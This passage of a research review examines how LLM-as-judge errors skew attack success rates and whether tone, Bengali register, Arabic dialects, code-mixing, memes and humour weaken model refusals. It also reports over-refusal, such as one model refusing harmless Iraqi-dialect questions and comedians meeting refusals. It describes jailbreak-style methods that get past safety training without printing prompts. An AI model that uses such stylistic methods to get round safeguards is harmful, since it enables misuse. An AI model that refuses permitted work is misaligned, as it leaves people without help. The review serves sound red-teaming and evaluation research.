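The first part is the real failures the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relationship for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the standard correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

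Suppose 10% of a model's replies are unsafe, whether the prompts are plain or sarcastic, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. If the judge flags 95% of the unsafe replies to plain prompts, the observed ASR is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 10.4%. If it flags only 70% of the unsafe replies to sarcastic prompts, the observed ASR is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 7.9%. The study would report an ASR gap of −2.5 points, and sarcasm would appear to make the model safer even though the model's rate of unsafe replies was the same.

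| Case | True ASR | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies passed | Observed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 10% | 95% | 99% | 10.4% |
| Sarcastic prompts, more harm missed | 10% | 70% | 99% | 7.9% |
| Sarcastic prompts, more false alarms | 10% | 95% | 90% | 18.5% |
| Sarcastic prompts, worse model and more harm missed | 13.6% | 70% | 99% | 10.4% |

In the last row, the model does behave worse on sarcastic prompts, but the judge's errors hide the entire difference. False alarms can distort the score even more, because most replies are safe and even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

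The error rates in this table are invented, but those that Eiras and colleagues measured have a larger effect. HarmBench's judge flagged 88% of unsafe replies and passed 78% of safe ones when the replies were in their original form. When they were rewritten as stories, it flagged 64% of the unsafe replies and passed 86% of the safe ones. With a true attack success rate of 10%, this change in style would lower the observed rate from 28.6% to 19.0%.

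Researchers who know s and t can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed ASR + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

For the second row of the table, this gives (0.079 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.99 − 1), or 10%, which is the true rate. But s and t have to be measured on replies in the style under test. If the researchers used the 95% from plain prompts in place of 70%, they would get 7.3%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 7.9%.

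Measuring s and t requires people to label replies. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 by hand for each new attack or defence. If the true ASR is 10%, a random sample of 100 replies would include only about 10 unsafe ones. A judge that catches 95% of unsafe replies would catch nine or ten of those, and a judge that catches 70% would catch about seven, so 100 labels could easily be too few to distinguish the two judges. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled replies narrowed the 95% interval to just under 10 percentage points, which is still too wide to detect a gap of 2 or 3 points. They show that choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to label, instead of labelling equal numbers, narrows the interval for the same effort.

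The correction also works badly for weak judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that it becomes unstable when s + t − 1 is small. For ShieldGemma on stories, that figure was 0.26, so a 1-point error in the observed ASR would become an error of almost 4 points in the corrected ASR.

### Judges that already resist tone

The scoring problem may still be solvable. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts when replies opened with a refusal, the worst result in that test. Its general instructions had told it to judge content and not tone, and had warned it about replies that refuse and then supply the harmful detail. A shorter rubric told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to look only for specific, usable harmful content. With that rubric it changed only 1.7% of its correct verdicts, one of the better results.

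Other judges did not need this help. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked from the general instructions and changed 0.4% of its verdicts after an opening refusal. No wrapper changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which is less than its own inconsistency. Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-sized chat models to limit cost, so their results may understate how well the strongest current models judge.

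Judges may not fully follow even a good rubric. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers gave judges altered definitions of safety. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new definitions required changing more than 15%. Judges may therefore follow a rubric most closely where it matches what they learned in training. An instruction to ignore sarcasm could fail if a judge has learned to treat sarcastic replies as harmless, or as rude and therefore unsafe.

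Beyer and colleagues acknowledge a practical defence of automatic judges: language is ambiguous, no rule will cover every case, and there is no other affordable way to score replies on a large scale. Waiting for a perfect judge would rule out plain benchmarks too. It makes more sense to measure how much a judge's verdicts depend on style and to publish the result with the attack success rate (ASR), as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Running the models for their whole experiment cost less than $10. Adding a sarcastic wrapper would cost little more, although people would still have to label a sample of replies that are sarcastic throughout.

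## Whether tone and register alone change refusals

If safety training mostly teaches models to recognise blunt wording, a frightened or chatty version of a harmful request should succeed more often than the plain one. But if the very large gaps in earlier studies came from disguising the request, an ordinary change of tone should matter much less than those gaps suggest. Two studies test everyday style directly, one varying tone in English and the other register in Bengali. Several others cover dialect and code-mixing, and their results conflict.

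### Eleven tones and a 57-point rise

Panda and Rai put 512 harmful prompts into eleven tones and sent them to 16 models, among them GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. They report that style raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 57 percentage points. That increase was in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model whose ASR went from 7.0% on the original HarmBench prompts to 64.5% on GPT-4.1's rewrites of them. The largest Qwen model's ASR rose only from 1.5% to 7.0%.

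The paper has one table of results by model and another by tone, and the two are hard to reconcile. Averaging the first across the 16 models, and the second across the eleven tones, gives these figures:

| Source of the prompts | Original wording | A single tone, average (range) | Styled with templates | Rewritten by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 7.4% (2.3–13.8%) | 19.8% | 36.1% |
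| MultiJail | 4.9% | 4.7% (2.6–6.9%) | 19.8% | 28.8% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 11.3% (9.7–12.8%) | 45.4% | 48.7% |

On HarmBench, the last two columns show 19.8% and 36.1%. These are most likely the share of prompts for which at least one of the eleven versions drew an unsafe reply. They cannot be averages over the eleven tones, because the most successful single tone reached only 13.8%.

This is an inference, because the paper does not define the count. But Panda and Rai say the rises show "at least one linguistic style" getting past the safeguards. Every HarmBench percentage in the table by model is also a multiple of 0.5, which fits 200 prompts with one result each. Counting all eleven versions of each prompt separately would give 2,200 results, and the percentages could then differ by much smaller steps.

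Counting this way can produce a large rise even if tone has no effect. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of replying unsafely to any version of a request, and the eleven tries are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is:

1 − 0.93¹¹ ≈ 0.55

If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, a single plain version would succeed 7% of the time, while at least one of eleven styled versions would succeed 55% of the time. But the tries are not independent, because a request that fails in one tone is more likely to fail in another. That would explain why the HarmBench averages are well below 55%.

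A fairer comparison would also try eleven neutral paraphrases of the plain request. Repeating the same words would add little, since the researchers set the temperature to zero. Without the paraphrases, we can learn something from the 57 points about a persistent attacker who keeps changing tone, but very little about a frightened person who asks once.

### What a single tone does

The results by tone are more useful for the person who asks only once. On HarmBench, the curious (13.8%), fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%) tones had a higher ASR than the original wording, and the other eight had a lower one. Passive-aggressive, the closest of the eleven to sarcasm, had the lowest ASR at 2.3%. It was also second lowest on MultiJail, at 2.7%.

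Taken at face value, these figures suggest that gentle tones slightly weaken refusals and hostile tones strengthen them. That would count against the idea that any departure from plain wording makes a model less likely to refuse. It would also be mildly reassuring about hostile sarcasm, though not about friendly sarcasm.

The JailbreakHub results are a reason not to take the paper's results by tone at face value. All eleven tones scored between 9.7% and 12.8%, compared with 32.1% for the original wording. Flattery, grief and threats are unlikely to all make models about 20 points safer. The rewriting may have changed more than the tone, or the two tables may use different denominators, since the paper does not state the denominator for the results by tone.

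Another part of the study suggests that the rewriting changed more than tone. To test a defence, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 turn the styled prompts back into neutral language before the models saw them. If only the tone had changed, these neutral versions should have scored about the same as the original prompts. They did on HarmBench, at 11.0% against 10.4%, but on JailbreakHub they averaged 5.7% against 32.1%, so something that had made the original prompts effective was lost. GPT-4.1 was told to keep the meaning the same, but the paper reports no human check of the rewrites.

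The researchers regard the success of this defence as causal evidence that style drives the failures. Whether it is depends on how many neutral versions each prompt had, which the paper also leaves unclear. If each prompt had only one, the ASR would have fallen simply because the model faced one try instead of eleven.

A different problem with the handwritten templates is that many of them set a tone and also press the model to answer. For example, some plead or threaten to switch to another product, which sad or angry people don't necessarily do.

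### Formal and casual Bengali

BanglaSafe, the Bengali benchmark, compares registers directly and gives a clearer result. Islam and colleagues report a strict score and a loose score that also counts partly harmful replies as unsafe.

| Condition | Purpose suggested by the prompt | Loose ASR | Strict ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | None | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| Institutional English | Research | 53.4% | 20.8% |
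| Formal Bengali | A newspaper investigation | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Casual Bengali mixed with English | Help from a friend, or a personal emergency | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Institutional Bengali | An official case file | 55.7% | 14.0% |

On matched requests, the loose ASR was 17.0 points higher in formal Bengali than in casual Bengali (95% interval 15.2 to 18.8). It was higher for the formal version in 17 of the 18 models. In the other, a very small Bengali model, the two rates were almost level and both under 5%. Switching from direct English to formal Bengali made a difference of 13.0 points, and adding a researcher's introduction to the English request made a difference of 2.9 points.

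The mixed, chatty form therefore did better than formal Bengali, and it also had a lower average ASR than direct English. If safety weakened as language moved away from standard English, both results should have been the opposite.

The comparison with English varies a lot between models, though. The loose ASR was lower in casual Bengali than in direct English for 12 models and higher for the other six. Mistral Medium 3's rate fell from 93.6% in English to 70.0% in casual Bengali, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 14.5% to 70.0%. Choosing a model for Bangladeshi users by its English score could therefore be a serious mistake. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked much safer than Llama-3.3-70B (14.5% against 51.4%), but in formal Bengali it looked much less safe (87.9% against 42.5%).

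Formal Bengali was the worst condition by the loose score but about five points safer than direct English by the strict score, because half of all replies to formal Bengali prompts were only partly harmful. Casual Bengali had the lowest ASR on both scores, so it was safer than formal Bengali whether or not partly harmful replies are counted.

The registers were easy to tell apart. The two native speakers agreed on 93.7% of the sample, but this slightly overstates their agreement on register because the sample included English prompts, which they only had to mark as outside the Bengali scale. English accounts for two-fifths of the machine-drafted set from which the sample came. If the sample had the same share and every disagreement concerned Bengali, the speakers agreed on about 90% of the Bengali prompts, which is still good agreement.

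### Register or purpose

The native speakers could not check whether register caused the gap, because each register in BanglaSafe also has a different purpose. The formal prompts read like material for a newspaper investigation, and the casual ones read like a message to a friend.

The purpose of the request probably matters. One of the researchers read 200 of the partly or fully harmful replies to formal prompts and found that 194 (97%) were written as newspaper investigations, with features such as invented bylines, section headings and quotes from named experts. The models appear to have treated the prompt as a request for an article. Islam and colleagues call this task reframing and attribute it to the formal register. But a casual message asking for help with a newspaper article might have produced similar replies.

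The judge's instructions also affect the size of the gap. Under these instructions, a reply in the form of an article counts as partly harmful if it names tactics or channels, however journalistic it sounds. This rule is reasonable, since criminals can use information from an article too. But newspapers legitimately describe how frauds work, and a more lenient rule would reduce the loose ASR most in the formal condition, where such articles are common.

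Researchers could separate the effects of register and purpose by writing prompts for each purpose in both formal and chatty language, which BanglaSafe does not do. For example, a user can ask for an article in chatty language or for personal help in stiff, official language. If the formal versions still had a higher ASR when the purpose was the same, register would be the likely cause.

It also has no harmless prompts for comparison, as its builders acknowledge. Models may have refused casual messages more often because they detected the harm in them, or because they are more likely to refuse casual Bengali in general, even when it is harmless. In the second case, they would also refuse a Bangladeshi teenager's innocent question more often if it were phrased casually.

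### When code-mixing makes models less safe

*Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, presents almost the opposite picture. It calls code-switching (another name for code-mixing) a potent way around safety filters and suggests that mixing dilutes the keywords those filters depend on. One of the main studies behind this view, *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (2024), found an attack success rate 46.7% higher than for standard English prompts across ten models. However, its prompts combined words from several languages, which is not how most bilingual people write.

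Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, used a more natural kind of mixing. They rewrote harmful English questions so that about 60% of the content was in another language, which also supplied the grammar, and 40% was in English. They did this for ten languages and tested three small models. The table shows average ASRs for questions about widely recognised harms.

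| Model | English | Code-mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% |

The rises were smaller on a second set of questions about sensitivities specific to each culture, partly because two of the models already had an ASR of about 75% in English.

Llama-3.1-8B was tested in both this study and BanglaSafe, with opposite results for Bengali. Banerjee and colleagues found that its ASR rose from 40.5% in English to 59.4% in mixed Bengali and English. In BanglaSafe, its loose ASR fell from 12.1% in direct English to 3.7% in casual mixed Bengali.

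Several differences could explain this. Banerjee and colleagues used a formula to mix the languages, whereas native speakers wrote or checked every casual prompt in BanglaSafe. BanglaSafe's casual prompts also seem to contain much less English, though the two studies measured it differently. The studies also differ in the harms they cover and in their scoring rules. Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge breaches of cultural respect and neutrality as well as safety.

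The cause of the rise in the earlier study is also unclear. The study compares code-mixed prompts with English ones but has no version entirely in Bengali or Hindi, so the change of language may account for much of the rise. For the widely recognised harms, every English percentage is consistent with a set of 74 questions per culture, but most of the code-mixed percentages aren't, so the two sets of percentages may be based on different numbers of questions or replies.

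Banerjee and colleagues looked for a mechanism by estimating how much each word of a prompt influences the reply. In one example, an English word for destruction scored 0.92 out of 1, while its Hindi equivalent in the mixed-language version scored 0.33. This fits the idea that mixing languages weakens the influence of alarming words. However, such scores describe a change inside the model and don't prove that it caused the unsafe reply.

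BanglaSafe's results give some support to their concern. Among its institutional Bengali prompts, those with more English were somewhat more likely to get an unsafe reply (a correlation of 0.25). For formal Bengali the correlation was only 0.08. But this may be because the prompts with more English contained more technical terms and were more specific. Even so, the low ASR for casual Bengali can't show that mixing languages is harmless, because those prompts also differ from the others in register and purpose.

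*Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators, found a much smaller effect on filters when it compared code-mixed prompts with their English translations. ShieldGemma, a guard model, flagged 2.13% of prompts as unsafe in English but passed them in mixed form. For Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, the figure was 5.27%. But ShieldGemma passed more than 90% of the prompts in either form, so fewer than 10% could have gone from flagged to passed. These results are for prompt filters and may not hold for a chatbot's own refusals.

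### Arabic dialects

Arabic allows a test of ordinary variation in style, because people across the Arab world write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic and talk to each other in regional dialects. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) put 8,270 harmful prompts into standard Arabic and then translated each one into the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan varieties. The translations added no new purpose, plea or flattery, so this comes closer than the other studies to changing style alone.

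| Model | ASR, standard Arabic | ASR, dialects | ASR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% on average | −0.8 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% on average | +1.5 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% on average | +3.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% | +2.0 to +4.6 |

The first three models specialise in Arabic. ALLaM's average change was not statistically significant. Qwen's rise was significant in every dialect, and the other models' rises were significant on average. The three Arabic models ranked in the same order in all six varieties, so testing only in standard Arabic would have ranked them correctly but missed how much worse Karnak and Qwen became.

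These averages give eleven categories of harm equal weight, so one small category, intellectual property, has a large influence. Qwen's ASR in that category rose from 3.0% in standard Arabic to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects. This alone added between 1.3 and 2.7 points to Qwen's average. Without the equal weighting, Qwen's overall ASR rose from 1.4% to between 2.5% and 3.6%.

A model translated the prompts, and native speakers checked only 120 of the Egyptian versions. Real dialect is more varied than a translation, so the gaps might be larger or smaller for prompts people write naturally. The study does avoid much of the trouble that styled replies cause for judges, because 98.5% of a sample of 1,440 replies from the three Arabic models were in standard Arabic, whatever variety the prompt used.

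For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write the prompts instead. They sent 500 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects to seven models, and their judge labelled between 0.2% and 4.6% of each model's replies unsafe. These overall rates do not separate standard Arabic from dialect, and the prompts in different varieties are not translations of one another. The true rates are probably higher, since the judge agreed only moderately with a human annotator (kappa of 0.44).

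Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the seven models, so its ASR was no higher than 4.6%. In BanglaSafe, its ASR across all conditions was 57.8% under loose scoring and 12.3% under strict scoring. The difference probably comes more from the prompts and scoring rules than from the languages, Arabic and Bengali.

### Harmless requests in dialect

Dialect can also affect over-refusal, and the studies disagree on this too. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. They wrote the request for a one-sentence response in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In other versions, the user wrote in standard English and stated their race or nationality.

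Refusals were more likely when users stated an identity, especially for Black users, but almost never occurred when users wrote in dialect. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", which is misleading because the test used harmless encyclopedia sentences, where answering is usually right. Their finding that replies to dialect prompts were more negative, particularly about politics and religion, is a better reason for concern.

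Only the instruction changed, and the Wikipedia sentence stayed in standard English. Each dialect had only one wording, and both included a request for help that the plain instruction lacked. The study therefore shows that two specific instructions reduced refusals. It does not show whether speakers of these dialects generally get fewer refusals, or how models handle harmful requests in dialect.

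*Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic and civic knowledge, found the opposite effect in one model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 harmless questions testing comprehension of Iraqi dialect, and none in standard Arabic. No other system in the study refused any. The official reason was a restriction on cybersecurity content, although the refused questions were about ordinary words such as *khosh* (roughly "nice").

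The refusals contained no generated text, so a separate safety filter may have blocked the questions before the model could answer. With only 50 questions, the 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from about 6% to 24%. The result is still a clear example of over-refusal that a set of only harmful prompts would not detect.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) recommends measuring refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together for this reason. It also points out that a reply which doesn't refuse a harmful request isn't necessarily harmful, so studies that report only refusals can reach different conclusions from studies that report unsafe replies.

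### More than one style at once

All these tests change the style of a whole message or only its opening line. None systematically varies register within a message, for example by putting a legal phrase in the middle of casual chat.

The closest evidence on combinations comes from ordinary tasks. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, gave four models questions from six general benchmarks in standard English, in English with the kinds of mistakes learners make, with typing errors, and with both. They then compared the combined loss with the two separate losses:

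interaction = (loss from learner English + loss from typing errors) − loss from both

If learner English lowered a model's score by 3 points, typing errors lowered it by 4 and the two together lowered it by 9, the interaction would be −2, because the combined drop is 2 points larger than the sum of the separate drops.

Combining the two changes usually hurt performance more than either did alone. On multiple-choice and other closed questions, the combined loss was generally close to or less than the sum of the separate losses. On open-ended tasks, it varied by model and scoring method and sometimes exceeded that sum. These results measure task performance, not refusals. But requests in safety benchmarks are also open-ended, so results from testing formal and casual prompts separately may be a poor guide to messages that mix the two.

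## What tests of humour and sarcasm have found

Researchers also disagree about whether humour and sarcasm pose a safety problem of their own. Several studies test how models classify or write jokes, but very few test how they respond to harmful requests made in a joking style. None of the studies discussed here compares plain and sarcastic versions of the same harmful requests.

### Joking requests

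Cisneros-Velarde found in 2025 that humorous framing can weaken refusals, and suggested that the models' safety training might not generalise to humorous contexts.

The closest thing to a benchmark of joking requests is *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which paired real internet memes with harmful and harmless written instructions to make 50,430 test items. The study tested 14 open models that accept images, with 1 to 38 billion parameters. Averaged across the models, the attack success rate was 24.2% for the harmful instructions alone and 45.8% with the meme attached. The rate rose in every model, by between 7 and 44 points. When the model had described the meme earlier in the conversation, the average was 37.3%. The models refused no more than 3% of the harmless instructions in any condition, so the memes caused little over-refusal.

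Humour may not be the reason for these large gaps. The instructions are plain, and any joke is in the picture. GPT-4o wrote each instruction to suit its meme, so the picture also supplies context that the instruction lacks on its own. Lee and colleagues report that models were more vulnerable to memes than to AI-generated pictures or pictures of text, which suggests that the presence of an image isn't the whole explanation. A better control would be an equally relevant picture without a joke. The models are also fairly old and small, and the two with the lowest ASR on text alone were among the largest.

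### Classifying jokes

There is more evidence on whether models can tell a harmful joke from a safe one. Sharshar and colleagues tested this with the collection of English and Arabic jokes, images and videos described earlier. The table gives recall, the share of harmful jokes that a model labels harmful. The first figure in each cell is for implicit harm, which a reader has to work out, and the second is for explicit harm.

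| Model | English text | Arabic text | English images | Arabic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9% / 90.4% | 71.9% / 85.6% | 49.7% / 88.5% | 42.0% / 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% / 79.4% | 47.1% / 65.6% | 45.1% / 80.5% | 42.0% / 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% / 69.4% | 62.4% / 77.8% | 33.7% / 81.2% | 41.9% / 68.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% / 57.3% | 47.8% / 69.4% | 10.5% / 61.3% | 23.3% / 43.7% |

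GPT-5.2 handled implicit harm in English text almost as well as explicit harm. With English images, it caught most of the explicit harm but missed half of the implicit harm. This may be because the model has to combine a picture with a caption when neither is offensive alone.

The instructions may also have contributed. For written jokes, the researchers asked whether the joke contained any sensitive, offensive, inappropriate or harmful content. For images, they gave a narrower list that included hate, sexual content and intent to demean. A joke that merely touches on disability could count as harmful under the text instructions but not the image ones, which would lower recall on implicit harm in particular.

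High recall can also be a sign of indiscriminate flagging. ALLaM, a model that specialises in Arabic, caught 92.0% of the implicit harm and 98.3% of the explicit harm in the Arabic text, more than any other model in the table. But its overall accuracy was only 55.8%, so it must have wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the safe jokes. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe jokes in the English text. About 86% of the videos are harmful, so labelling every video harmful would be about 86% accurate, but none of the models reached 70%.

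A more basic problem is that the paper defines harm in two ways, as demeaning or targeting someone and, more broadly, as raising a theme that could cause discomfort. Whether a model's answer counts as an error can depend on which definition is used. In one example, the annotators labelled a mild pun about genitals as explicitly harmful because the innuendo made it unsuitable for a general audience. GPT-5.2 recognised the innuendo but called the joke harmless, partly because it demeaned nobody. That answer is wrong only under the broader definition.

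The seven annotators agreed with one another far more than annotators of sarcasm usually do, with a kappa of 0.87 for text, 0.84 for images and 0.81 for videos. They evidently shared a standard for what was harmful, but all seven were native Arabic speakers and five lived in the Middle East or North Africa, so they may judge an English joke differently from readers in London or Chicago. Some of the cases where models "missed" harm are therefore disagreements about standards, and the published figures don't show how many.

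### Writing jokes

A model that writes jokes might use stereotypes because they get laughs. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on six open models. They collected Reddit jokes that relied on stereotypes, kept 10,000 openings that were harmless on their own, and had each model write five new endings per opening. Automatic raters then scored the results for humour, stereotypes and toxicity.

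The raters scored the more offensive jokes as funnier on average. A language model acting as judge rated 80.9% of the strongly stereotypical machine-written jokes "hilarious", compared with 68.7% of those without stereotypes. The second figure is high enough to suggest that the judge applies the label more readily than most people would. The correlations were also weak, at about 0.10 between humour and stereotypes and 0.21 between humour and toxicity. A separate humour model was trained on Reddit votes, so its scores partly reflect what Reddit users like. It gave average scores up to 7% higher to stereotypical jokes and about 6% higher to toxic ones, with larger differences in some models.

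The toxicity measure is even less convincing. A specialised classifier labelled 70.9% of the jokes toxic, while the language-model judge labelled 34.6%. The judge also labelled about 82% of a set of serious headlines toxic, possibly because of grim subjects such as war or crime rather than anything offensive in the writing.

Dogra and colleagues also used human ratings from an earlier study, in which people had judged whether satirical headlines by three models were funny. Here are the shares that the automatic judge considered stereotypical:

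| Model that wrote the headlines | Rated funny by people | Rated not funny by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| Mistral | 23.5% | 15.4% |

All three differences point the same way, but the counts are small. The percentages for GPT-4 are consistent with 8 of 39 funny headlines and 5 of 55 unfunny ones. Reconstructing the other rows the same way and adding all three together gives 25 of 117 funny headlines (21%) and 21 of 158 unfunny ones (13%). By a simple test, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if there were no real effect. For toxicity, two models showed small differences in the expected direction and GPT-3.5 showed the opposite. The human evidence that offensive jokes are funnier is therefore suggestive at best.

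The models kept producing stereotypes even when told not to be offensive. The share of stereotypical jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6% for one model and from 60.9% to 43.9% for another, while toxicity fell by no more than 2 points. The openings came from jokes that originally had stereotypical endings, so these rates are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary requests, such as a limerick for a colleague's retirement. Even so, telling these models not to be offensive seems to be a weak safeguard.

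A humorous reply can still be safe. *HumorReject* (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 to deflect harmful requests with a joke instead of a standard refusal. On 100 harmful instructions, the original model refused 96 and gave 97 safe replies. The retrained model joked in 95 replies, refused only twice and gave 100 safe replies. The study tested joking in place of help, which is easier than writing a good joke about a sensitive subject. Its results show that counting only refusals could badly misjudge the safety of a model that declines with humour.

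### Making ordinary text funny

Cui and colleagues surveyed 45 stand-up performers from one comedy community and found that more of them used language models to refine or review scripts (71.1%) than to find ideas (46.7%). Among those who used AI, 31.4% had met safety refusals. That figure is consistent with 11 of 35 people, nine of whom had met refusals occasionally and two frequently.

The researchers suggest that performers may have trouble recognising risky material. The models could equally have been over-refusing, since comedians often write about sex, death and religion without wanting to hurt anyone. The survey did not establish which scripts the models refused or whether the refusals were reasonable. It is still useful evidence that refusals affect people who write humour for a living, a group that safety benchmarks rarely cover.

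Cui and colleagues also tested what happens when models turn unfunny text into comedy. As a baseline, they had five models continue existing jokes. In the rewriting tests, they first showed each model an example in which plain text became a risky joke. The model then rewrote either the same plain text or a different one. These are the averages across the five models, with mild and severe cases added together:

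| Task | Toxic | Stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a joke | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Rewriting a different text after the example | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| Rewriting the text from the example | 14.3% | 8.5% |

The last row is the least informative, because the models had seen a risky version of the text they had to rewrite and could imitate it. When the example came from a different text, toxicity still rose by almost 5 points, but stereotypes hardly changed. The rise in toxicity is also hard to attribute to humour, since the example may have taught the models to be offensive. To separate the effect of humour from that of the example, the researchers would have needed to ask for a funny rewrite without an example, or with a harmless one.

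The baseline can also be compared across the two studies. In both, models completed jokes and a language model judged the toxicity, but Dogra and colleagues' judge rated about 35% of the jokes toxic and Cui and colleagues' rated 6.5% toxic. The models, jokes and judges all differed, and human experts reviewed the verdicts in the later study, so a figure for how often "AI humour" is toxic means little without those details.

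The same paper includes an analysis of more than 30,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Humorous posts were more likely to be unsafe than other posts, particularly in the categories "edgy" and "manipulative". In discussions of identity, socialising and politics, more than half of the unsafe posts were humorous. One advantage of these posts is that nobody wrote them as a safety test, but the pattern doesn't show that humour made them unsafe. Agents may joke more about sensitive subjects, or annotators may be more inclined to see edgy posts as humorous. The share of unsafe posts that were humorous also doesn't show by itself that humorous posts were more likely to be unsafe. If half of all political posts were jokes, we would expect about half of the unsafe ones to be jokes even if humour made no difference.

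### Whether models understand the joke

Some failures may happen because the model doesn't understand the joke. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested comprehension in English and Mandarin Chinese with multiple-choice questions. In the humour questions, the model must pick the ending that completes the joke. Some jokes are short texts written for testing, and others come from the scripts of two television comedies.

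| Model | Humour, short English texts | Humour, English scripts | Humour, Chinese scripts | Irony, English scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 78.3% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.3% | 61.7% | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| Native speakers | not tested | 66.0% | 66.5% | 85.0% |

Open models still do poorly on humour on average, but their scores vary widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash outscored the native speakers on the Chinese scripts, while Llama-3.3-70B scored worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only proprietary model tested, outscored the native speakers in both languages.

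That lead deserves some caution. The scripts appear to supply only 20 humour questions per language, since the 60 questions cover three topics and the scores are consistent with 20. The English jokes come from *The Big Bang Theory*, whose scripts are online, so a model may have seen them in training. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names to make recognition harder but kept the dialogue. The answer counted as correct is the ending the scriptwriters wrote, and a person might prefer another.

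When they got a question from the scripts wrong, models chose a literal reading more often than people did. On Chinese irony, literal readings made up 75.6% of the models' errors and 15.0% of the native speakers'. Prompting the models to consider what the speaker was thinking reduced the share of literal readings, but some of these errors became wrong guesses at a hidden meaning.

Tests of sarcasm show a similar trade-off. *Sarc7* (Xiong, Gao and Jeong, 2025) tests whether models can sort lines of television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm, including deadpan, polite and self-deprecating, or label them as not sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.37, where 1 is perfect and every type counts equally. A human annotator scored 0.67. The models are now old, and the task requires finer distinctions than a chatbot needs to make. For example, a chatbot helping someone with a noisy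 neighbour must recognise that "another free concert" is a complaint, but it needn't decide whether the remark is deadpan or polite.

The false alarms matter more for safety, because a chatbot that looks too hard for hidden meanings could start to mistake ordinary playfulness for hostility. Xiong and colleagues prompted models to compare the emotions in a conversation before choosing a label. With this prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 50% of deadpan remarks, up from 33% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but its accuracy on non-sarcastic remarks fell from 91% to 66%. In one scene, a man teases a friend by calling him a big liar, and every model labelled the banter as obnoxious sarcasm.

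English television is also a narrow source of sarcasm. *The Register Gap* (2026), a study of Nigerian public discourse, points out that switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm, and that existing sarcasm benchmarks miss this. A benchmark that tested one style at a time, or translated every prompt into Standard English first, would leave out this kind of sarcasm.

### Whether understanding makes a model safer

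Some model errors reported in *Harm or Humor* fit the idea that a model with a better sense of humour would be safer. GPT-5.2 flagged the joke "What do fat computers eat? Megabytes" as body-shaming, although the annotators saw only a pun about computers. It also passed a joke about mixing human and goat DNA as innocent wordplay, missing the sexual implication. Better comprehension would probably fix both errors, the first of which resembles over-refusal.

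It would not fix the error with the pun about genitals, because GPT-5.2 had understood that joke. The Gemini results support the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but caught less of the harmful humour in all eight comparisons in the earlier table, with the largest gaps on images. After inspecting the outputs, Sharshar and colleagues concluded that Gemini 3 Pro often judged harmful jokes more permissively. In English text it even caught less explicit harm than implicit harm, which would be surprising if comprehension were the main obstacle. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe English jokes, so users who dislike prudish chatbots might prefer it.

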